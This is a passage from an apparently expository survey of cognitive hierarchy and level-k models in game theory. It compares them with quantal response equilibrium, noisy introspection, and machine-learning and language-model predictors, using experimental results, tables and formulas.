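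The model doesn't explain how players judge the benefit of thinking further, because a player can't know what another step is worth until she has taken it. In the Arizona game, the second step was worth about 30 points to a Column player and the third was worth nothing, since both lead to L. But a step-1 Column player believes that R is her best choice, so she sees nothing to gain from more thought. Researchers must therefore assume how people judge the value of thinking, and if they freely choose both the benefit and the effort of each step, they can explain almost any number of steps. Comparisons that change only the stakes or the opponent test the model better than a good fit does.

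### Cognitive ability and experience

If each step of reasoning takes effort, people who find reasoning easy should take more steps. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (2016), David Gill and Victoria Prowse gave people Raven's matrices, a 60-question test of visual reasoning, before having them play repeated guessing games. People with higher scores reasoned at higher levels. An earlier version of the paper also reported that high scorers were more likely to converge towards equilibrium and earned more.

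Cooper and colleagues used a 15-question version of the test. Higher scorers chose higher levels more often, but the estimated chance of being someone who changes levels fell only from 94% near the bottom of the scores to 87% near the top, and the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it unlikely that confusion alone causes the inconsistency.

Other tests give weaker results. Georganas and colleagues gave students five quizzes, and neither the IQ quiz nor the memory quiz predicted their levels. Only a short test of resisting intuitive wrong answers predicted their earnings. Level-2 players did best because most opponents were at level 1, so more steps didn't mean more money. Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of test predicted depth of reasoning, but short-term memory did not. These memory results seem to weaken Camerer and colleagues' justification for the Poisson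 form, which rested partly on the limits of working memory and cited an experiment with 67 people in which memory did predict strategic choices.

Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, measured the effect of experience. In their experiment, 394 students at Purdue University played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Two players chose whether to cooperate or defect in each round, with a 75% chance of another round. Defecting always pays more within a single round, so everyone above level 0 would defect, and one round of choices couldn't show how deeply they reasoned.

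Gill and Rosokha had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas by picking one of ten plans for the whole game, such as always defecting or copying the partner's previous move. In the first and last games, students also estimated how often other people picked each plan, and earned more for accurate estimates. A level-1 player expects others to pick all ten plans equally often, and a level-2 player expects them to pick the plans a level-1 player would pick. The estimates are needed to tell the levels apart, because players at both levels may choose always to defect when cooperation pays little.

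| Choice and beliefs fit | First game | 25th game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Among students who fitted only one level, those one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Experience raised the chance by 22 points. Gill and Rosokha used the allowance for error that sorted the most students into a single level, but the effects persisted with other allowances. Roughly a third of the students still fitted neither level, so the result describes a shift only among people whose behaviour the model can explain.

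The stated beliefs also give some support to the uniform step-zero rule. In the first game, 187 of the 394 students were in groups whose beliefs were spread almost evenly over the ten plans, though some may have had no idea what others would do. By the last game this had fallen to 113, so an estimate of τ from beginners would understate how many steps of reasoning experienced players use in these games.

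### Populations and individuals

People can change levels from game to game while the share of people at each level stays about the same. Cooper and colleagues fitted a model in which each person's level is fixed to four of their classes of game, then used it to forecast the fifth, the price game. It predicted average prices of 131, 133, 162 and 163 in the four versions, and the actual averages were 131, 133, 157 and 164. A model that let people change levels described individuals much better, but its forecasts were about as accurate.

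That success depends on the games being similar enough. In the undercutting games of Georganas and colleagues, 28% to 33% of students were classified as level 1 in every game. In their guessing games, the level 1 share ranged from 37% to 71%, and the level 0 share rose from 1% to 43% between two games with quite similar rules.

For a population of students facing a new one-shot game, a τ between 1 and 2 is a reasonable first guess, and a Poisson distribution usually describes adequately how the number of steps varies among them. τ can change with the players' education and experience, the stakes and the type of game. The number of steps a person takes in one game is useful mainly for predicting her choices in close variants of that game. Her cognitive ability affects how likely she is to take more steps, but nobody has yet found a test that reliably predicts how many she will take in a different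 kind of game.

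## Rival explanations: noisy choices and noisy beliefs

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, attributes departures from Nash equilibrium to noisy choices, whereas the CH model attributes most of them to wrong beliefs. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using only choices from a single game.

### Noisy choice with correct beliefs

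In the most common version of QRE, a player picks strategy j with probability

p_j = e^(λU_j) / [e^(λU_1) + … + e^(λU_m)]

Here U_j is the expected payoff of strategy j, m is the number of strategies, and λ measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. Economists call this the logit rule. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always picking the best response. When λ is positive, she is less likely to make a mistake that loses more points. With λ = 0.15, a strategy worth 1 point less than another is 86% as likely to be chosen, and a strategy worth 10 points less is 22% as likely.

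A player's expected payoffs depend on the other players, who also choose noisily. In a QRE, each player's choice probabilities follow from the formula, given the others' actual choice probabilities. As in Nash equilibrium, one has to solve for all players at once.

Small errors can build on one another. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number. Both earn the lower of the two, and the player who named the lower number also gets a bonus. Nash equilibrium predicts the lowest possible number whatever the size of the bonus, but in experiments people name lower numbers when the bonus is larger, as QRE predicts. With a larger bonus, players lose more by naming the higher number, so they lower theirs, which gives their partners a reason to go lower still.

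### The same prediction for different reasons

*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) reports a stag hunt experiment in which Row's risky strategy appears as two identical rows. Each role had 29 people. The table gives the payoffs, the choices, and the best fit of each model. The CH and QRE columns come from the models' formulas with the published parameters.

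| | L | R | Observed | CH, τ = 0.44 | QRE, λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 21, 21 | 10, 20 | 24% | 21% | 21% |
| **Risky (copy)** | 21, 21 | 10, 20 | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| **Safe** | 20, 10 | 20, 20 | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| **Column picks L** | | | 34% | 32% | 31% |

In the CH model, 64% of players take no steps of reasoning and choose at random, while everyone else always picks the safe option. In QRE, every player tends to pick the safe option but sometimes doesn't. The log-likelihoods are −46.72 for CH and −46.74 for QRE, so the data can't distinguish the two models.

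Doubling every payoff would distinguish the two models. With τ fixed, the CH model would still predict a 57% share for the safe row. Under QRE, doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so the predicted share would rise to 89%.

### Putting both models in one family

Rogers and colleagues connected the two models by letting people differ in λ. In truncated QRE, a step-k player has λ = γk, where γ is estimated. The player believes that everyone else takes fewer steps, and is right about the relative proportions of those lower-step players. Step-0 players have a λ of zero, so they choose at random. Step-1 players respond noisily to random play, and step-2 players respond a little less noisily to a mixture of step-0 and step-1 players.

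As γ grows, players above step zero make fewer mistakes, and the predictions approach those of the CH model. Rogers and colleagues proved this for almost all games. The exceptions are those in which a player at some step has two equally good choices. If players instead know the true spread of λ in the population, the result is heterogeneous QRE, and if everyone also has the same λ, it is ordinary QRE. CH and QRE therefore differ in whether people who reason make mistakes and in whether they overlook others who reason as well as they do.

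To find out which matters, Rogers and colleagues had 74 students at Caltech and UCLA play 17 matrix games once each. Twelve were Stahl and Wilson's games with new payoffs, and four contained duplicated strategies. The next table shows how much each model's log-likelihood exceeds that of random guessing. A model that reproduced every observed share exactly would exceed it by 274 points.

| Model | Parameters | Lead, fitted to each game | Lead, one fit for all games |
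|---|---|---|---|
| CH | 1 | 226 | 90 |
| QRE | 1 | 195 | 137 |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 2 | 197 | 146 |
| Truncated QRE | 2 | 236 | 165 |

The CH model fits better than QRE when each game has its own parameter, but much worse when all the games share one. Its estimates of τ ranged from 0 to 13.9 across games. This is partly because a small change in τ can make everyone at some step switch to a different strategy, whereas QRE predictions change smoothly with λ.

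Letting people differ in λ adds only 9 points to QRE's pooled score if they know how much others differ. The gain is 28 points if they also overlook people who reason as far as they do. These results are evidence for both noise and overconfidence. The pooled estimate of τ is 0.53 in the CH model and 1.57 in truncated QRE, close to the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues recommended. The CH estimate is lower because the model needs many step-zero players to account for stray choices.

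### Where the two models part

CH and QRE scores differed by 5 points or more in only five of the 17 games. CH was ahead in four of those, and QRE was ahead in the fifth, a Stahl–Wilson game shown here with the payoffs to the player making the choice.

| Own choice | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C | Observed | QRE | CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | 59 | 51 | 17% | 11% | 33% |
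| **B** | 91 | 27 | 51 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| **C** | 51 | 43 | 53 | 63% | 64% | 33% |

In this game, everyone choosing C is an equilibrium. Against random play, the expected payoff is 56 for B, 49 for C and 40 for A, so step-1 players choose B. At τ = 1.5, step-2 players choose A and all higher-step players choose B. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts no better than random guessing at any value of τ, while QRE's predictions are within a few percentage points of the actual shares.

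CH won most clearly in a game of matching pennies with duplicated strategies.

| | L | R | R (copy) | Observed | QRE | CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 50, 10 | 10, 20 | 10, 20 | 78% | 51% | 73% |
| **D** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 | 10% | 24% | 14% |
| **D (copy)** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| **Column picks L** | | | | 71% | 33% | 50% |

L earned Column players 12.2 on average against the rows people actually chose, while R earned 17.8. QRE players know what Row does, so they can't prefer L by a wide margin. But a step-1 Column player expects Row to choose each of the three rows a third of the time. Since D appears twice, he expects D two thirds of the time and picks L.

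This success depends a lot on the step-zero rule. Without the duplicate rows, a step-1 Column player would expect U and D equally often and value L and R equally. The duplicates do not change the strategic situation, but they change how often a uniform random player chooses U rather than D, and people here behaved as if that mattered.

The students also played 25 rounds of a betting game in which each player had private information. QRE fitted it 22 points better than CH, and truncated QRE fitted it 27 points better than QRE.

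### Expecting others to make mistakes

Players in level-k models with errors act as if nobody else makes any, whereas those in the noisy introspection model expect noise. *A Model of Noisy Introspection (2004)* presented the original version, in which a player's guesses grow noisier with each further layer of what she thinks the other thinks. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, used a simpler version with levels:

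p_0 = random choice, and p_k = the logit response to p_(k−1)

A level-2 player responds noisily to a level-1 player who also responds noisily. Without noise, this is the level-k model. As the number of levels goes to infinity, it becomes quantal response equilibrium (QRE), provided that the choice probabilities converge.

They tested it by rearranging Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game. The ten amounts appear in a row of boxes, and a player wins the bonus if her box is immediately to the left of her partner's. In the baseline version the amounts rise from 11 to 20 from left to right, which reproduces the original game. In the extreme version they fall from 19 to 11, with 20 at the far right.

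If level-0 players take the 20, level-1 players in the extreme version should take the 11 beside it, and level-2 players the 12. Only a level-9 player would take the 19, but a substantial fraction of people in the experiment took it. Asking for 19 instead of 20 gives up only one point and earns more if the partner asks for 18.

Goeree and colleagues estimated each model on the baseline game, then used the estimates to predict choices in five other versions and what people said they expected others to do. On their scale, random guessing scores 0% and predicting the exact observed frequencies scores 100%. The level-k and equilibrium models in the table allow for errors, which are less likely the more they lower the player's payoff.

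| Model | Choices | Stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy introspection | 81% | 64% |
| QRE | 79% | 66% |
| Nash equilibrium | 63% | 44% |
| Level-k, level 0 takes the 20 | 60% | −5% |
| Level-k, level 0 random | 49% | −1% |

The equilibrium's score for beliefs is an upper bound, because it uses an error rate fitted to those same beliefs. The level-k model does worse than guessing on beliefs because its players expect everyone to make the same choice, but only 14 of the 432 forecasts named a single box.

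QRE predicts the group's choices about as well as noisy introspection, but it does not allow for differences between players. Each of the 144 students played each game three times without feedback, and they made the same choice all three times in 27% of cases. Noisy introspection predicts 17% and QRE predicts 6%.

Goeree and colleagues did not fit the CH model because they expected it to perform much like the level-k or equilibrium models. The CH prediction for the extreme game depends on the step-zero rule. If step-zero players request 20, as seemed obvious in the original game, step-1 players request 11 and step-2 players request 12, which is badly wrong. If step-zero players choose at random, step-1 players request 19 and players at the next three steps request 20. At τ = 1.5, this version predicts that 36% of players request 19 and 45% request 20. The actual share for 20 was 27%, so this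 version predicts too many requests for 20 but is right that high requests are popular.

Noisy introspection has failures too. Wolff (2023, *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*) reports that none of the popular behavioural models predicts the main pattern of choices in a class of simple discoordination games, although noisy introspection accounts for about half of the individual observations.

### Changing beliefs within the hierarchy

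Two other groups kept the hierarchy of steps and changed what players believe about it. Chong, Ho and Camerer (2016), in *A generalized cognitive hierarchy model of games*, gave the beliefs a parameter α:

g_k(h) = f(h)^α / [f(0)^α + … + f(k−1)^α], for h below k.

At α = 1, players' beliefs are the same as in the original CH model. With a larger α, players overestimate the share of the most common type below them, which Chong and colleagues interpret as stereotyping. With τ = 1.5, a step-3 player's beliefs about steps 0, 1 and 2 are 28%, 41% and 31% at α = 1, and 10%, 73% and 17% at α = 5. As α approaches infinity, she expects only step-1 players. Chong and colleagues also replaced the uniform step-zero rule with one in which players tend to avoid the lowest payoffs. The generalized model fitted 55 games from four data sets better than either the CH or the level-k model.

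A very large α would correct one of the CH model's worst errors in the guessing game. At τ = 1.5, everyone above step 1 would expect to face only step-1 players and would choose 22, instead of 27 or 24. The model would then predict the clusters at 33 and 22 that Nagel found, though not the smaller one near 14 among newspaper readers.

Koriyama and Ozkes (2020), in *Inclusive Cognitive Hierarchy*, let players recognise that others may reason exactly as far as they do. The sum in the denominator of the belief formula then runs up to f(k), and h can equal k. This adds no parameter, but a player's choice must be a best response to a mixture that includes her own choice, so the researcher has to solve for an equilibrium at each step.

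A similar change had worsened the fit in Camerer and colleagues' data, but Koriyama and Ozkes proved that the change matters most when a player wants to offset the combined errors of the whole group. When such groups are large, the CH model predicts that players will overcorrect wildly, while the inclusive model predicts that higher-step players will approach equilibrium.

Their experiment was a jury vote with 140 participants. A box of 100 cards was equally likely to be blue or yellow, and 60 of the cards matched its colour. Each juror saw 10 cards, and the majority vote decided the verdict. A correct blue verdict paid 900 points and a correct yellow one paid 200. On average, jurors voted blue when they saw more than about four blue cards. If step-0 players always vote blue, a step-1 player in the CH model thinks all the other jurors do so, and compensates by almost always voting yellow.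 If she allows for others like herself, she needs between four and five blue cards to vote blue, which is much closer to what the jurors did.

The improvement depends on the step-zero rule, as the log-likelihoods for juries of five show. Equilibrium with errors scores −223.

| Step-zero rule | CH | Inclusive model |
|---|---|---|
| Always vote blue | −366 | −191 |
| Vote with the majority of one's own cards | −241 | −223 |
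| Always vote yellow | −304 | −226 |
| Random threshold | −240 | −213 |

Koriyama and Ozkes chose the first rule, which is the best for their inclusive model and the worst for CH. With the random threshold, the lead shrinks from 176 points to 27. The inclusive model ranks first under every rule, but its lead over equilibrium with errors is clear under only two.

They also report that the inclusive model comes closer to the spread of guesses in seven sets of guessing-game data. But the model also has a drawback in these games. At τ = 1.5, no one above step 0 chooses 33, one of the most popular numbers in Nagel's data. A step-1 player who allows for others like herself chooses 22 instead, and higher steps choose lower numbers.

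### How much a good fit proves

Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote in 2004 that QRE almost always explains the direction of departures from Nash equilibrium and should replace Nash as the benchmark. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how informative such success is. QRE can be described as a model in which a random error is added to the value of each strategy and players pick the strategy with the highest total. The logit rule follows from assuming that the errors are independent and all have one particular distribution.

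Haile and colleagues proved that without this assumption, QRE can match any set of choices in any single game, as long as each strategy has positive probability. Letting the errors have different distributions for different strategies is enough, and so is letting errors with the same distribution be correlated.

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example in which one option is worth 1 and another is worth 2. The error on the better option is always zero. The error on the worse option is +2 nine times out of ten and −18 otherwise, which averages to zero. The player then picks the worse option 90% of the time.

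Their remedy is to require "regular" responses. Among other conditions, players must choose better strategies more often than worse ones, and must choose a strategy more often when its payoff rises. No regular QRE can fit the matching pennies game above, because 71% of Column players chose the strategy that earned less. *S Equilibrium (2023)* describes another game whose choices no regular QRE can match, and one that the logit version fits perfectly. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis (2016)* analyses a game in which Column must choose his first strategy between 33% and 41% of the time in every regular QRE.

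The same criticism applies to the CH model if researchers can choose the step-zero rule freely. They can put everyone at step zero, set the rule equal to the observed frequencies, and fit any data perfectly. Fixing τ at a sensible value doesn't remove the problem, because the step-zero rule still affects every higher step, as it did in hide-and-seek.

Letting the step shares vary freely while step-zero players choose uniformly is less dangerous, but it can still make the model fit data it would otherwise clearly miss. In the Stahl–Wilson game above, with 36% step-zero players, 17% step-1 players and 47% step-2 players, the model predicts 12%, 29% and 59% for A, B and C, close to the observed 17%, 20% and 63%. Step-2 players choose C because they believe they face about two random players for every step-1 player. No evidence outside these data suggests such shares, and with slightly more step-1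 players, step-2 players would choose A. Whatever the shares, the model cannot predict that more than 25% of players choose a given dominated strategy in a four-strategy game, because only step-zero players choose it.

If level-0 players choose uniformly and levels follow a Poisson distribution, the CH model has one parameter, like logit QRE, and data can clearly contradict it. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose measuring how restrictive a model is by fitting it to random, made-up data, and they apply the method to the Poisson CH model. If a model fits almost any made-up data well, its fit to real data is little evidence for it.

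Haile and colleagues recommend testing QRE across related games while restricting how the errors may change between them. The equivalent test of the CH model keeps τ and the step-zero rule fixed across games, as Rogers and colleagues did when they fitted a single τ to all 17 of their games.

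## Predicting play in new games

A model with more free parameters will almost always fit past choices better, whether or not it describes how people think. Testing each model on games that were not used to estimate its parameters removes that advantage. Camerer and colleagues took a step in this direction by predicting each of their five data sets with a τ estimated from the other four. Later contests used many more games and more models, including machine-learning programs that look for patterns in the choices without assuming how people reason.

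The standard method is cross-validation. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model's parameters to nine tenths of their games, scored it on the rest, and repeated this with different games held out. They kept all the choices from each game together when splitting the data. Otherwise a flexible model could learn how some people played a game and predict the other players' choices in it, but that would not help it predict play in a new game.

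The models that best fit the training games were not the ones that best predicted the test games. Within a data set, a model held the same rank in training and testing only 45% of the time. One eight-parameter model ranked fifth in training and fourteenth in testing.

### Limited reasoning combined with noise

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the CH model with level-k, QRE, noisy introspection and quantal level-k, their name for a model that Stahl and Wilson used in 1994. In this model, players at levels 1 and 2 respond noisily, and level-2 players may be wrong about how noisy level-1 players are.

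The CH and level-k models scored almost the same on most data sets. QRE and noisy introspection predicted play better than both on five data sets and worse than both on five others, including the pool of all ten sources. Quantal level-k, which combines limited reasoning with noisy choice, did best overall. When Wright and Leyton-Brown sorted the games by structure instead of source, QRE did better than all the other models only in games solvable by two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies. The Arizona matrix game is one of these games.

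One of the five fitted parameters in quantal level-k looked odd, because level-2 players seemed to believe that level-1 players responded to payoffs only about a third as strongly as they really did. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that the model was approximating CH beliefs, since a mixture of random players and level-1 players looks much like a group of very noisy level-1 players. They therefore tested 29 variants that differed in players' beliefs, the form of the noise and the number of levels. The scores below are exponents of ten, so a score of 90 means that the test data were 10^90 times as probable under the model as under random guessing.

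| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CH, exact best responses | 1 | about 90 |
| Level-k beliefs, noisy responses, Poisson shares | 2 | 106.9 |
| CH beliefs, noisy responses, Poisson shares | 2 | 110.5 |
| Original quantal level-k | 5 | 108.7 |
| Highest-scoring variant, with level-k beliefs up to level 3 | 7 | 113.5 |

These numbers are large because each one covers about 1,390 choices. A score of 90 means that the model gave a typical choice 16% more probability than guessing did, and a score of 110.5 means 20% more. In a game with three strategies, guessing gives each strategy 33%, so these scores correspond to probabilities of about 39% and 40%. In the two-parameter comparison, CH beliefs beat level-k beliefs by far more than the sampling error, but the gain is only about 0.6% per choice.

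The seven-parameter variant scored higher still, but its score varied much more from one random split to the next. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter CH model with noisy responses for predicting one-shot games. They suggest starting with τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20, with payoffs in cents. At that λ, if one option is worth 10 cents less than another, a player picks it 14% as often.

Without noise, the best τ is much lower than the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues proposed. It is between 0.70 and 0.76 on the pooled data in the detailed analysis, though the paper's introduction gives 0.51 to 0.59. Only one of the ten sources, Stahl and Wilson's 1994 experiment, supports a value near 1.5. The estimate was only 0.22 in the four games with more than five strategies, so the low values are probably not due to three-strategy games being too small to reveal the higher steps.

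At τ = 0.73, 48% of players take no steps of reasoning, compared with 33% at τ = 1.12. The share is lower because noisy responses explain some choices that could only come from step-zero players in the original model. Wright and Leyton-Brown see the remaining third as a sign that many people don't reason about others, which is partly why they later estimated the step-zero rule from data.

### The most common choice

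In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang gave the models the easier task of naming the strategy that most people would choose. They started with 86 laboratory games with three strategies per player. As a benchmark they used decision trees, which learn a series of yes-or-no questions about a game, such as whether a strategy is part of an equilibrium. The strongest version, called bagged trees, grows many trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

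They then made two more sets of 200 games each and recruited players online. One set had random payoffs, and they designed the other to make the models fail. The table gives the share of held-out games in which each rule predicted the most common choice.

| Rule | Laboratory games | Random payoffs | Designed to fail | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A pure equilibrium strategy, at random | 42% | 57% | 43% | 49% |
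| Level 1, same as CH | 72% | 87% | 36% | 63% |
| Level 1 with risk aversion | 79% | 92% | 41% | 68% |
| Bagged trees | 77% | 86% | 73% | 74% |

The CH model shares a row with level 1 because the two always gave the same answer. Every τ up to 1.25 did equally well on the laboratory games, and no higher value did better. The same limit came up in the market entry game. Up to that point, step-1 players outnumber all higher-step players combined, so their choice must be the model's most common choice. At τ = 1.5, higher-step players can change the model's most common choice, but this didn't improve its predictions. The steps above 1 therefore add nothing to predicting the most common choice, though they do help predict the shares of the less common choices, as an earlier version of Fudenberg and Liang's work found.

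Fudenberg and Liang examined the games that the trees predicted correctly and level 1 did not, to see what the theory had missed. In the game below, the first three columns of numbers are the payoffs to the player making the choice. The CH column is calculated from the cognitive hierarchy model's formulas.

| Own choice | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C | Observed | CH, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
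| **A** | 45 | 50 | 21 | 81% | 7% |
| **B** | 41 | 0 | 40 | 6% | 33% |
| **C** | 40 | 100 | 0 | 13% | 60% |

Against random play, C yields 46.7 on average and A only 38.7, so step-1 players choose C. But C may yield nothing, while A yields at least 21. In the other games of this kind, people also preferred a strategy that was almost as good on average and varied less.

Fudenberg and Liang therefore made level-1 players somewhat risk-averse by raising each payoff to a power α before averaging. The best α for the laboratory games was 0.625, at which level-1 players prefer A to C in this game. Adding this one parameter raised accuracy from 72% to 79%, slightly above that of the trees that had prompted the idea.

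Play in the laboratory games could reflect either risk aversion or equilibrium reasoning. The working paper by Fudenberg and Liang prints nine games that a single decision tree predicted correctly and level 1 did not. In all nine, everyone choosing the popular strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, so those games can't distinguish the two explanations. The random games are better evidence for risk aversion, because the risk-averse rule was right in 92% of them and the equilibrium rule in 57%.

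Level 1 did better on the random games than on the laboratory games, and the difference seems to come from the games rather than the players. When online players played the laboratory games, level 1's predictions were correct 68% of the time, close to the 72% for the original subjects. Random payoffs tend to produce strategically simple games, often with a dominated strategy or only one equilibrium.

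### Games designed to defeat the model

To find games that the improved level-1 rule predicts poorly, Fudenberg and Liang trained a program on the first two sets of games to estimate the share of players who would follow the rule in a game. They then generated games at random and kept the first 200 for which the estimate was half or less. Forty people played each game.

The risk-averse rule then correctly predicted the most common choice in only 41% of the games, and level 1 and the CH model did so in 36%, barely better than guessing. Bagged trees reached 73%, so people's choices were still predictable. A much simpler tree, with only two questions, suggested that this was because people tend to play an equilibrium that pays both players more than every other equilibrium does. Predictions from this rule alone were right in 65% of the designed games.

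| Own choice | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C | Observed | CH, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90 | 30 | 45 | 72% | 7% |
| **B** | 80 | 55 | 37 | 28% | 85% |
| **C** | 30 | 5 | 70 | 0% | 7% |

In this game, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose the same strategy, whichever of the three it is. The best of these equilibria gives each player 90. Against random play, the expected payoff is 57.3 for B and 55 for A, so step-1 players choose B. All higher-step players also choose B, because it is the best response to both random play and B. Raising τ makes the prediction worse. People seem to have looked for the outcome that was best for both players, as the theory of team reasoning suggests, but the CH model doesn't include this kind of reasoning.

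Neither rule works well across all 486 games. The risk-averse rule was right in 68% of them and the best-equilibrium rule in 56%. Fudenberg and Liang built a hybrid that uses features of a game to estimate which rule is more likely to be right, then applies that rule. It was right in 79% of the games, compared with 74% for the bagged trees. The choice of rule depends mainly on whether the game has an equilibrium with high payoffs for both players that level-1 players would miss. In 116 games of this kind, the best-equilibrium rule was right 72% of the time and the risk-averse rule 22%.

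Fudenberg and Liang chose the designed games for their difficulty, so these games are not typical. The results show that the CH model fails badly on a recognisable class of games, but not how common such games are. The model is right 87% of the time on one set of games and 36% on another, so its overall accuracy depends on the mix. Fudenberg and Liang say it is hard to know which mix matters most for economics.

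### How much there was to predict

Accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing the ceiling. If half the players in a game choose A and the rest split between B and C, no rule that names one strategy can be right about more than half of the individual choices. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define completeness as the share of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures:

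completeness = (error of guessing − error of the model) / (error of guessing − lowest achievable error)

A score of 0% means the model is no better than guessing, and 100% means no model using the same information could do better. An earlier version of that work, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), estimates the lowest achievable error with a lookup table. For each game, the table records the most common choice among some of the players and predicts that the others will make it too. The paper applies the measure to the CH model on three overlapping subsets of the games that Fudenberg and Liang used. Here an error is a wrong prediction of one person's choice, and guessing is wrong about 66% of the time.

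| Games | CH error | Lookup error | Completeness of CH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 games without dominated strategies | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| 161 games in which level-k play misses a much higher joint payoff | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| 175 games in which one strategy is far better against random play | 28% | 27% | 97% |

The CH model makes fewer errors in the second row than in the first, but the choices there were also easier to predict, so the model is equally complete in both. The 97% in the last row comes from games that suit the model, since one strategy stands out to anyone who expects opponents to play randomly.

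The model again predicted the level-1 choice in every game, so its scores describe level 1 as much as the hierarchy. The lookup table uses data on how other people played each game, which a forecaster of new games never has. It is useful as an upper benchmark for accuracy, but it can't predict play in a game that nobody has played.

### Fitting made-up data

A high completeness score may mean that a theory has found something true about people, or that it is flexible enough to fit anything. The restrictiveness measure in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* separates the two. Fudenberg and colleagues draw random choice shares for each game, refit the model to them, and compute

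restrictiveness = average error of the model on made-up data / average error of a simple baseline on made-up data

The baseline here gives every strategy the same probability. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can fit any invented data, and 1 means it fits such data no better than the baseline. A good theory should score high on both measures.

Cumulative prospect theory is a leading account of how people value lotteries. It is 95% complete on one standard set of two-outcome lotteries, but its restrictiveness there is only 0.28, so it would also have fitted most of the invented data well.

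The researchers used the payoff tables of 466 games from Fudenberg and Liang's collection. They required only that the made-up players choose a dominated strategy at most a third of the time and a dominant one at least a third of the time. They then compared how well three models predict the full distribution of choices.

| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH, exact best responses | 1 | 0.992 | 43.6% |
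| Level 1 with noisy responses | 1 | 0.970 | 72.7% |
| CH with noisy responses | 2 | 0.971 | 72.9% |

The CH model with Poisson shares and a uniform step-zero rule can hardly fit the made-up data, so its fit to real choices isn't due to flexibility.

The model's completeness is lower here than in the previous table because the measure now depends on the whole distribution, and a model is penalized heavily for assigning low probability to a popular choice. Exact best responses can produce this kind of error, as in the game where 81% chose a strategy that the CH model expects 7% to choose. Adding noise raises completeness by 29 points with almost no loss of restrictiveness.

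When a model already includes noisy responses, adding the hierarchy improves its score by only 0.2 points, less than the margin of error. A model in which everyone responds noisily to random play does as well as one with several steps of reasoning. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison, however, the hierarchy did help. A noisy model with only levels 0 and 1 scored 87.4, while the noisy CH model scored 110.5. These scores correspond to about 16% and 20% more probability per choice than guessing.

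The mix of games probably explains the disagreement. More than a third of Wright and Leyton-Brown's games can be solved by deleting dominated strategies, and in such games a second step of reasoning often changes the best choice, as it does for Column in the Arizona game. Most of the games in the restrictiveness study had random payoffs or came from the set designed to make level-1 play with risk aversion predict poorly. Higher steps don't seem to help much in the random games, and in the designed games they often lead to the same wrong prediction.

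### Neural networks and language models

Decision trees can use only the features that researchers give them, while a neural network can learn its own from the payoffs if it has enough data. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) reports that a network trained on a large set of computer-generated games with two players and two strategies each predicted people's choices better than the behavioural models did. It finds that a game's complexity affects both how accurately people respond to their beliefs and how far they reason about others, which a model with one τ and one λ for all games leaves out. This is consistent with Alaoui and Penta's idea that people reason further when the effort is worth it, and differences in complexity may be one reason why estimates of τ vary so much between games.

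In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) had a language model play the part of human subjects, with written instructions that described various depths of strategic reasoning. Using fewer than 200 choices from Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game, they found the mixture of instructions that best reproduced people's play. They then tested the mixture on variants of that game and on four new games with other number ranges, where it cut prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with the same language model without special instructions.

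Instructions with no basis in theory did worse. These included instructions to act like a historical figure or a particular personality type, or to choose certain numbers. They could match people's choices in one variant but failed in others. This result gives stronger support to the idea that people reason in steps than a good fit to a single game would, because Manning and Horton tested the instructions on games they hadn't used to select them.

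For the main test, they varied the rules of the 11–20 game, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the way players share the money, in every possible combination. This gave 883,320 games, some cooperative, some in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and many with a dominant strategy. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. The simulated players had been created months before the new games were written. In the average game, the simulated players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the uninstructed language model did, 1.48 times as much as the CH model and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium.

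On this measure, equilibrium did slightly better than the CH model, unlike in most of the earlier contests. Because the games were a random sample, the comparison holds for the whole family of 883,320 games, but not for games outside it. The language model was GPT-4o, and the much stronger models available in late 2026 might forecast better. Anyone can trace a wrong CH prediction to the step that caused it, but it is still hard to tell which parts of what a language model learned in training produce its forecasts.

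## Games with private information and games played in turns

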